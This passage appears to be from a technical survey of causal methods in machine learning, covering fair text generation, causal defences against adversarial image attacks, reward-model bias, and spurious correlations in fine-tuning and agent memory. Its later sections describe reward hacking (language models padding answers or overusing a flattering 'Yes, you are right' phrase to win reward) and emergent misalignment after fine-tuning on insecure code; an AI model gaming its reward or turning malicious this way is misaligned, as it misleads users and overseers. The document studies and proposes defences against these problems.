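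The fairness condition requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance over all the scores they might have had in the other group. For the applicant with the highest chance, this is possible only if all of those scores have that same chance. If any score could have become any other, everyone's chance must be equal, as in a lottery. A college could instead admit the best-prepared applicants from each group, with a few extra places for the disadvantaged group, and get more graduates and more diversity than with the lottery.

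The lottery result does not hold if group membership changes everyone's score by the same amount. If it always lowers scores by 5 points, as in the exam example in the previous section, cutoffs that differ by 5 points are fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect real effects to be less uniform.

The broader theorem depends on who counts as a stakeholder. In the college example, stakeholders care only about graduation and diversity, which leaves out anyone who values equal treatment for its own sake or objects to separate cutoffs. The example also ignores unfair treatment at college, which could affect who graduates. As stated, the theorem requires at least two categories, so it does not cover a limit on the average effect across all applicants. However, Nilforoshan and colleagues write that looser versions of path-specific fairness are typically dominated too. The theorem is a good reason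 to check a policy's outcomes before imposing a causal constraint on it, but it doesn't count against using path effects to diagnose a disparity.

### Generated text

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) applies path-specific fairness to text. In its example, an analyst who needs fictional applicants to test an employment service asks a language model for a story about a 40-year-old woman that includes her education, employment and salary. The analyst wants to remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep the effects that pass through education.

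This is harder than predicting a single outcome, because the model generates employment as an outcome and employment then acts as a mediator for salary. A prompt can also reverse the causal order, for example by giving a salary and asking for the person's sex.

The method requires representative data on the population, a credible causal graph and a user who chooses which effects to remove. It then has three main steps:

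1. Adjust the population data to remove the chosen effects. This keeps each person's rank among similar people, much like the percentile matching in the previous section.
2. Draw a record from the adjusted data that fits the details in the prompt.
3. Tell the language model to write a story containing exactly those values, and check that it has done so.

The population model therefore determines the education, job and salary, and the language model only describes them in text. This makes the method usable with models whose weights are private, but it leaves the language model's own associations unchanged.

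For some choices of permitted paths, the causal effect is not identifiable without stronger assumptions. Suppose the analyst permits effects of sex on salary through employment but not through education alone. Education affects both employment and salary, so the calculation needs the education the same person would have as a man along one path and as a woman along the other. No data show both values for the same person. According to Okanović and colleagues, the analyst can avoid this problem by permitting every variable that sex affects and that directly causes a permitted variable.

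The experiments used four language models with 4 to 31 billion parameters, three US surveys and one synthetic population. One of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, also extracted the attributes from all the finished stories. Before removing any effects, the method reproduced the population's causal effects more closely than three ways of prompting alone, including one that put the estimated probabilities in the prompt. When it removed all three kinds of effect, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap included zero in all 20 combinations of model and outcome, though such intervals do not rule out small gaps. Permitting effects through education in the synthetic data left a larger salary gap, as intended.

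These measurements cover only attributes such as salary and employment. A story could give a woman the same job and salary as a man and still describe her in a stereotyped way.

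## Causal defences against adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. A photograph of a frog may look the same to a person after the change, while the model now labels it an aeroplane. For an input x with label y, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes the model's loss as large as possible:

maximize over δ: ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

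The limit ε keeps the change small. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack.

The main defence is adversarial training, which puts the attacker's search inside ordinary training:

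minimize over θ: the average of [max over δ: ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y)]

At each step of adversarial training, the developer attacks the current model and then updates θ to lower the loss on the attacked images. Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, measured the effects on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised accuracy against AutoAttack, a widely used combination of attacks, from 0% to 43%, but lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 94% to 84%.

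### Why stable features can still fail

An attacker chooses a change to the input by studying the model, while a natural shift doesn't depend on the model. Suppose a classifier adds up the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If every value moves by 8/255 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.02. An attacker who matches each direction to the sign of the weight moves the score by 0.96. The weights could work equally well in every training environment, so invariant risk minimization would give no reason to reject them.

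The worst-case guarantee for causal features does not solve this problem either. Even when the image causes the label, a trained network only approximates the annotators' judgement, and the attacker searches for the inputs where the approximation is worst.

Liu and colleagues point out that any claim of robustness must specify what the model is robust against. For adversarial examples, this means stating ε and what the attacker knows. The tests below mostly assume an attacker who knows all the model's weights.

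### The attack as an intervention

*A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) treats an image X as the effect of three causes. For handwritten digits, Y is the digit, Z is the writing style, and M is a manipulation such as shifting the digit sideways. A valid attack is an intervention on M, which does not change how Y and Z produce the image. The intervention cuts any arrow into M, so the model does not need to adjust for a confounder of Y and M.

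Deep CAMA learns to generate images from three causes: the digit's label, the manipulation applied to the image (M), and all other factors. It classifies by Bayes' rule, choosing the digit that is most probable given the image. For unchanged training images, it sets M to zero. It adapts to manipulated images by fine-tuning only the parts of the network that handle M, which requires no labels.

Deep CAMA worked well on shifted digits. Training an ordinary network on vertically shifted digits made it worse at classifying horizontally shifted ones, but deep CAMA did not have this problem. Fine-tuning on 1% of the manipulated test images was enough to improve its accuracy. Deep CAMA was also more accurate than an ordinary network on adversarially attacked digits, and fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 points.

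Those 20 to 40 points depend on a generous setting in which the researchers fine-tuned on all the attacked test images. In a further test on photographs, they scored the attacked images before and after fine-tuning, so the attacker could not respond to the updated model. That test used only aeroplanes and frogs, because comparable generative classifiers got less than half of the unchanged images right when tested across all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Fine-tuning added 5 to 8 points in most cases but failed against one strong attack with a large ε.

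The causal graph also leaves out the attacks that matter most here, in which the attacker uses the label and the model's weights. These attacks make M depend on both, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design excludes them.

*CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) includes this dependence. In its causal graph, content causes both the image and the label, while style affects only the image. The image, the label and the model's weights all affect the attacker's change. Conditioning on the image, a common effect of style and content, creates the spurious correlation between style and label, so the graph needs neither a confounder of the two nor an instrument.

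On this account, an attack succeeds by changing how style relates to the label, given the image. CausalAdv tries to make that relationship the same in natural and attacked images:

1. Attack each training image, as in adversarial training.
2. Train the main classifier h on the attacked image.
3. From the same internal representation, compute a set of "style" numbers that are statistically independent of h's scores.
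4. Train a second classifier g to predict the label from those numbers, on both the natural and the attacked image.

The total loss, with weights λ, β and γ, is:

ℓ(h(x + δ), y) + γ ℓ(h(x), y) + λ [ℓ(g(style of x + δ), y) + β ℓ(g(style of x), y)]

With λ and γ set to zero, this is exactly adversarial training, so the terms in square brackets are the causal contribution. Their causal meaning is doubtful. In the graph, style alone carries no information about the label, so training g to predict the label from the style numbers should make those numbers encode content instead of style.

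### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable lets researchers estimate an effect without measuring the confounder. It must influence the supposed cause, be independent of the confounder, and affect the outcome only through that cause. In *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2023) give the example of the economist David Card's study of how education affects earnings. Ability and family background may affect both, so Card used distance to a college as the instrument.

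Suppose that people who grew up near a college have 14 years of education and earn $42,000 on average, while others have 13.5 years and earn $40,500. If living near a college affects earnings only through education and is unrelated to ability, the extra half-year of education accounts for the extra $1,500, so a full year of education would raise earnings by $3,000.

Tang and colleagues apply this idea to images in a method called CiiV. The cause is the image and the outcome is the model's prediction. The confounders are unobserved local patterns, such as textures and faint edges, that tend to occur with a class. The instrument is a random mask, modelled on the human retina, that keeps more pixels near a chosen centre than far from it.

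CiiV assumes that the signal from the object grows in proportion to the share of the image that the mask keeps, while the confounder's contribution stays constant. Let two masks keep shares a and b, let e be the object's full signal, and let c be the confounder's contribution. The outputs are then ae + c and be + c. Training penalizes the size of:

b(ae + c) − a(be + c) = (b − a)c

The object's signal cancels, so the penalty pushes c towards zero.

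The assumption about c is questionable, because masking half of an image also removes about half of any texture that covers the whole image. The texture's signal then shrinks in the same proportion as the object's, so the penalty doesn't suppress it. Tang and colleagues restrict their claim to fragile patterns that collapse under masking. A more basic objection is that the network's prediction depends only on the pixels it receives. A texture can affect that prediction only through the image, so there is no confounding path for an instrument to remove. The penalty may still help make predictions consistent across masks.

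In a test on artificial images, each shape usually appeared with blocks of a particular colour. Attacks on an ordinary network mainly recoloured the blocks, while attacks on a CiiV network changed the shapes. CiiV can evidently reduce reliance on such correlations, whether or not the mask is a true instrumental variable.

Kim and colleagues look for an instrument inside the network. They attack an image and record the features in a late layer before and after:

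- **Cause:** the features of the attacked image.
- **Outcome:** "causal features" that lead to the right label despite the attack.
- **Confounders:** unknown influences, possibly including features that predict the label but are easy to disturb.
- **Instrument:** the difference between the attacked and natural features.

One small network learns to turn this difference into features that give the right label, while another searches for the differences that make that task hardest. The method then trains a new classifier using adversarial training and a penalty, called CAFE, that pulls the classifier's predictions on attacked images towards those given by the causal features.

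To show that the instrument affects the outcome only through the cause, Kim and colleagues passed the difference alone through the rest of the network and got an accuracy of 0.0%. They conclude that the difference carries no helpful information by itself. But a constant answer would be right about 10% of the time on ten balanced classes. A score of 0.0% means that the difference reliably leads the network away from the correct label, as one would expect if the attacker had used the label to choose it. In CausalAdv's graph, the label is a cause of the attack. It is as if colleges had been placed according to each child's expected earnings, which would make distance to a college useless as an instrument.

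### Do the causal terms improve robustness?

The three more recent methods all report results on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. TRADES and HELP are variants of adversarial training:

| Causal method | Added to | Robust accuracy without it | Robust accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv | Adversarial training | 49.6% | 51.6% |
| CausalAdv | TRADES | 52.5% | 54.1% |
| CAFE | Adversarial training | 45.6% | 49.5% |
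| CAFE | TRADES | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| CAFE | HELP | 50.3% | 51.3% |
| CiiV | Ordinary training | 0.0% | 43.2% |
| CiiV | Adversarial training | 43.2% | 54.2% |

The CausalAdv and CAFE rows are for WideResNet-34-10, and the CiiV rows are for the smaller ResNet-18. Most of the robustness in the CausalAdv and CAFE rows comes from adversarial training. CAFE added between 0.6 and 3.9 points on CIFAR-10 across three types of network and five versions of adversarial training, and it added the most to the simplest version.

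Gains of this size are hard to separate from differences in training. Plain adversarial training scored 49.6% in one study and 45.6% in the other, with the same network, dataset, attack and ε. Even with its largest gain, CAFE only matched the other study's baseline.

The extra terms could also help for reasons unrelated to causation. When Zhang, Gong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, CausalAdv outperformed adversarial training under a standard attack by 2.5 points at each method's best checkpoint and by 5.4 points at the end of training. Much of the later advantage came from less overfitting, which many kinds of regularization can reduce. A second classifier of the same size without the "style" constraint would be a useful control, but Zhang, Gong and colleagues compared only versions of g that kept the constraint.

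### Attacks designed for the defence

A defence needs to be tested with attacks designed to break it, because standard attacks can fail for reasons that a determined attacker would overcome. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many robustness tests use mismatched models, unverified code or unequal computing budgets, and can create a false sense of security.

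Zhang, Gong and colleagues tested an adapted attack that added CausalAdv's loss to the attacker's objective. It lowered accuracy only from 51.82% to 51.68%. Running the standard attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy to 48.05%, so the adapted attack was not the hardest test. Kim and colleagues used six standard attacks in their main comparison, none designed around CAFE. The limited testing with adapted attacks is less of a concern because both methods add their causal terms only during training, and the trained model is an ordinary network without randomness. AutoAttack is well suited to testing such networks, and the small gains are probably real.

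CiiV is harder to judge because it keeps its randomness in use. It adds random changes in brightness to each masked image and averages several noisy versions. Averaging fewer versions leaves more noise, and the measured robustness rises sharply:

| Noisy versions averaged | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy against AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.4% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 48.4% |
| 3 (default) | 86.9% | 43.2% |
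| 5 | 88.3% | 37.9% |

Tang and colleagues believe that the noise suppresses more of the confounding patterns. The noise could just make it harder for the attack to find the best direction, in which case an attacker who averages over many random runs would do better. Tang and colleagues checked that attacks improve with more steps, that unlimited changes defeat the model, and that attacks without gradients are weaker, but they do not describe an attack that averages over the masks and noise.

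The masks and noise also account for most of CiiV's effect. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the masks and noise gave 18.3% robust accuracy without the causal penalty and 23.1% with it. Adversarial training gave 20.0%.

Evidence from non-causal defences is mixed. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined a method that combines predictions from noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. Its randomness and averaging had hidden useful gradients from the original attacks, and adapted attacks reduced the claimed robustness. But *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* found that a network modelled on early vision kept much of its robustness when the researchers switched off its noise during the attack. *Less is more* reports that averaging over randomness generally makes AutoAttack only modestly more successful.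 CiiV's 43% may therefore be close to its true robustness or well above it, and a direct test would be needed to determine which.

The retina-like sampling does not depend on the causal argument. *SAFER-AiD* (2025) combines similar sampling with simulated eye movements and justifies the defence with neuroscience. It reports a 15.2% increase in accuracy against gradient-free attacks at ε = 16/255.

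Larger models and more data have improved robustness far more than any of these causal terms. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack with ε = 8/255, about 20 points above the best result in the table. They used adversarial training with a much larger network and many synthetic images, but no causal model. Causal terms might still help at that scale. Adding CausalAdv or CAFE to such a model, with the network, data and computing budget held fixed, would show whether they still improve accuracy by one to four points.

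## Reward models and fine-tuning of language models

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour the reward model scores highly, even when the score is a mistake. It can therefore find a reward model's errors, much as an attacker searches for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Researchers call it reward hacking when a language model earns more reward this way without giving better answers.

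### Learning from preferences

A reward model r learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt x. An annotator marks one response as better, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference in reward into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Training the reward model r minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse)). A developer then trains the language model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

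The loss favours any feature that helps predict the annotators' choices. Suppose that annotators choose the longer response in 70% of pairs, and that the reward model can tell responses apart only by length. The best fit scores the longer response log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 points higher, whether annotators chose it for its padding or for the information it contained. A reward model can learn to favour agreement with the user in the same way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other easily counted features, such as paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type and words repeated from the question.

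Features such as response length may predict preferences well among the responses that annotators saw. However, reinforcement learning acts as an intervention on these features. It can make responses longer without making them better, which breaks the association that the reward model learned.

### A simulation of length bias

In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) simulates a case in which response length has no effect on preference. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both quality and length. Preference equals twice the quality plus noise. The reward model observes length exactly but quality only through a noisy measure.

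An ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, so padding a response by 10 units adds about 5.3 points to its score. Fokoué then applies double machine learning, which subtracts from each variable the part that a control variable predicts and compares the remainders. With this adjustment, the reported weight on length is close to zero.

This result depends on the measure of quality being noisy. If engagement and all the noise terms had a variance of 1, and engagement raised quality and length equally, the regression would give measured quality a weight of 1.2 and length a weight of 0.4. With an exact measure of quality, the weights would be 2 and 0. Length gets a positive weight because it carries information about quality that the noisy measure misses.

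The adjustment assumes that length has no effect on preference. As Fokoué describes it, the method subtracts the parts of measured quality and preference that length predicts, which leaves no length term to estimate. If the analyst instead treated length as the cause and controlled for measured quality, a linear model would give the original 0.53 again. With normally distributed variables, the same data would also fit a model in which length does affect preference, so the analyst must know beforehand that it doesn't.

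### Measuring an effect by rewriting twice

An auditor cannot measure a reward model's response to length just by comparing long and short responses, because they differ in other ways too. Rewriting each response helps, but like the edits discussed earlier, a rewrite may change more than intended. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for these unintended changes by rewriting twice:

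1. Label each response by whether it has the attribute, such as being long.
2. Ask a language model to reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to rewrite the result so that the attribute returns to its original value.
4. Compare the rewards of the two rewritten versions and average the differences.

In one example, a film review that starts with a vowel and is full of typos gets a reward of −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also fixes the typos, and the reward rises to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. A second rewrite starts with a vowel again but has no typos, and its reward is also −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero.

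Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must have the same distribution in both directions, and their effect on the reward must add to the other effects without interacting with them. The first assumption is doubtful for length, since shortening an answer tends to remove facts and lengthening it tends to add them.

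When Reber and colleagues added more typos to reviews that started with a vowel, the simple comparison and the single rewrite gave increasingly wrong estimates, while RATE's stayed near zero. For several leading reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison did. Some reported length bias may therefore be an artefact of how it was measured. RATE does not change the reward model, and they note that it is unclear how a measured effect translates into the behaviour of a language model trained on that reward.

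### Penalizing a named factor

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) applies the MMD penalty from the section on penalties to reward models. The method sorts responses into bins by a chosen factor, such as length, and penalizes differences between the bins' reward distributions. The unconditional version compares the bins across all responses, while the conditional version compares them separately within the preferred and rejected responses.

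To test the method on sycophancy, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on each reward model and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. The model trained on the ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 responses for 92.67% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this share to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty to 19.78%. However, the user in the prompt template always suggests the correct answer, so the experiment measures overuse of a phrase rather than agreement with false claims.

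When tested on length, both versions had higher win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. On DiscrimEval, a benchmark of decisions about people, the average measure of discrimination fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional version and to 0.058 with the unconditional one.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to classify reviews after linking every positive review to one concept, such as food. Both penalties reduced the measured bias for all nine concepts tested, but their effects on accuracy varied. For reviews that mention the concept, the accuracies included:

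| Reviews | Concept | Ordinary reward model | Conditional penalty | Unconditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Price | 71.5% | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| IMDB | Music | 74.0% | 55.7% | 88.4% |
| Amazon | Size | 54.1% | 85.9% | 53.3% |

The conditional penalty reduced bias more on IMDB but left the classifier barely better than guessing, so a developer would need to check both accuracy and bias before choosing a version.

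### When longer answers are better

Equalizing rewards across lengths is a mistake if length reflects quality. If long answers are more often complete, an accurate reward model gives them a higher average reward. A strong unconditional penalty would remove this difference, either by undervaluing completeness or by marking long answers down. The conditional penalty has a similar problem if longer answers are still more complete among the preferred responses.

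*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that spurious correlation alone does not explain length bias well, and that existing corrections often go too far. It proposes the narrower goal that length should not affect the reward when correctness stays the same. Math questions work well for testing this because a language model can write short and long versions of the same correct answer.

A correction can also shift the problem to another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on each response token. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models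 tend to favour confident answers.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem, even if the true quality of every response is known, because the language model will produce different responses after training and the score does not cover those. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend optimizing responses against the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy along with accuracy. Their experiment used a fixed penalty per token, so it does not show that the causal methods have the same side effect.

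### When nobody knows the spurious factor

RATE and the MMD penalty both require someone to name the factor. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead ask a language model what makes an answer good. Their method, Crome, builds extra training pairs from the reply:

1. List the qualities that matter for the question, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
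2. Rewrite an answer to make it better or worse in one of these qualities, and label the better version as preferred.
3. Attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair as a tie.
4. Keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain, and train on them together with the original data.

For a tie with reward difference d, the loss is −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]. Its minimum is 0.69, at d = 0, and it rises to 1.13 at d = 2. A model that gives extra points for length or formatting therefore has a higher loss on ties where neither answer addresses the question.

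RewardBench measures how often a model picks the better of two responses. Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs. These are the accuracies for models that compare two responses directly, built on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters:

| Method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
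| Ordinary training | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

With a Bradley-Terry reward model, Crome's average lead over RRM shrank to 2.0 points, and it trailed by 3.3 points on hard chat. Crome did better on 21 of 23 types of rewording that should not change which response is better. It still averaged 85.2% when a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the edits, so the gains did not depend entirely on having a strong model write them.

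Crome allows a longer answer to score higher if the added material improves it, which avoids the main problem with equalizing rewards. But its tied pairs train the reward model to ignore length only when both answers are off-topic. The model could score all off-topic answers equally and still favour padding in relevant ones. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that quality does not affect the spurious features, but a more complete answer is usually longer.

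Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate the two kinds of feature inside the network. Their method, CausalRM, has four parts:

1. An encoder splits the network's representation of the prompt and response into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part.
2. The reward depends only on the causal part, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold.
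3. A second predictor tries to guess the preference from the non-causal part, while the encoder learns to make this impossible.
4. A decoder reconstructs the original representation from both parts, so that the encoder cannot simply discard information.

The strongest baseline overall was GoalRM, which learns representations of the goal. On data unlike the training data, these were the results:

| Reward model | Preference accuracy, mathematics | Preference accuracy, dialogue | Language model's accuracy in mathematics |
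|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 59.7% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 60.7% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 62.3% | 89.6% |

The last column gives the accuracy of final answers after reinforcement learning. In mathematics, CausalRM's average reward also hardly varied with solution length, while the baselines mostly gave higher rewards to shorter solutions.

Yang and colleagues then added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected responses in the training data. On test data where the phrase was equally common in both, the ordinary model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than that of a model trained without the phrase. CausalRM lost 1.7 points. InfoRM, which limits the information in the representation but does not split it, lost 4.0 points, so limiting the information may account for much of the protection.

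It is unclear why the split should isolate shortcuts. A shortcut predicts preferences in the training data, so the encoder has to keep it out of the non-causal part. The decoder still needs that information, so training favors putting the shortcut in the causal part. The method therefore separates features that predict preferences from features that do not, but preferences alone are not enough to identify which predictive features are causal.

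### Removing an unwanted pattern during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can introduce spurious correlations even without a reward model. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats the dataset creator's intent as a confounder that determines both the task (writing vulnerable code) and the persona in every example (someone who hides the flaws on purpose). Earlier research supports this account, because the same code did not cause the misalignment when it was presented as teaching material.

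Their method, GRASP, needs no labels for the unwanted pattern:

1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA, a method that learns a compact change ΔW to each selected weight matrix.
2. Find the strongest single direction in each ΔW, given by its top singular vectors u and v.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the original.
4. At each training step, replace the gradient g with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ, which removes its component along that direction.

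The model keeps what it already represented along the direction, but fine-tuning can add little to it. By contrast, methods that delete the direction from the model's activations may remove something useful.

The method assumes that the persona shifts the weights in the same direction in every example, that a varied task spreads its effect over many directions, and that the persona's effect is much stronger than the task's. Let s be the size of the persona's average effect and t the size of the task's, which is spread evenly over r directions. Apart from sampling noise, the overlap between the direction found and the persona's true direction is then at least 1 − 2t/(s√r). If the persona's effect is five times as strong as the task's and the task's effect is spread over 100 directions, the overlap is at least 0.96.

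Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on insecure code, and on 1.5-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and on Reddit posts about finance:

| Training data | Unwanted change, normal → GRASP | Task score, normal → GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers: 4.0% → 0.0% | 93.9% → 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers: 2.7% → 0.5% | 2.28 → 2.28 out of 5 |
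| Finance posts | Probability of a right-leaning answer: 0.473 → 0.397 | 0.77 → 0.99 out of 5 |

On insecure code, the best earlier method that used labels left 0.5% of answers misaligned and had a task score of 84.8%. GRASP produced no misaligned answers out of 800, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%.

The finance results are less impressive than they look, because fine-tuning made the model more partisan and its advice worse even with GRASP. Before fine-tuning, the model had a 0.336 probability of giving a right-leaning answer and scored 1.69 for the substance of its financial advice. The posts were real, but the researchers selected them so that 70% leaned right.

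GRASP needs no labels because it assumes that the original model will predict an unwanted pattern less well than it predicts the task. It removes the strongest direction whether or not that direction is spurious. If the task were simply to answer in French, the strongest direction would probably be the task itself. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that plausibly met their assumptions, and they suggest that developers inspect the direction before removing it.

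### Stored experience in AI agents

An AI agent that saves past experiences can pick up spurious correlations without any change to its weights. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of a household agent that retrieves memories of a microwave because its task involves heating, then learns to go to the microwave whenever a memory mentions one. The paper tested four memory systems with three language models. On household tasks, adding the A-Mem system to Qwen3.6-27B raised accuracy from 51.9% to 76.3%, but the rate of spurious reasoning from unmeasured confounders rose from 7.3% to 61.8%. Its proposed remedy, CAMEL, subtracts the average representation of memories written in the same context, then favours memories whose relevance does not depend on features shared within a context. With the G-Memory system and a Llama 4 model, CAMEL reduced the rate of this spurious reasoning from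 57.6% to 38.3% and raised accuracy from 83.4% to 91.0%. The benchmark infers unmeasured confounding when two variables are associated but its graph shows no path between them, so a missing arrow could make a real effect look spurious.
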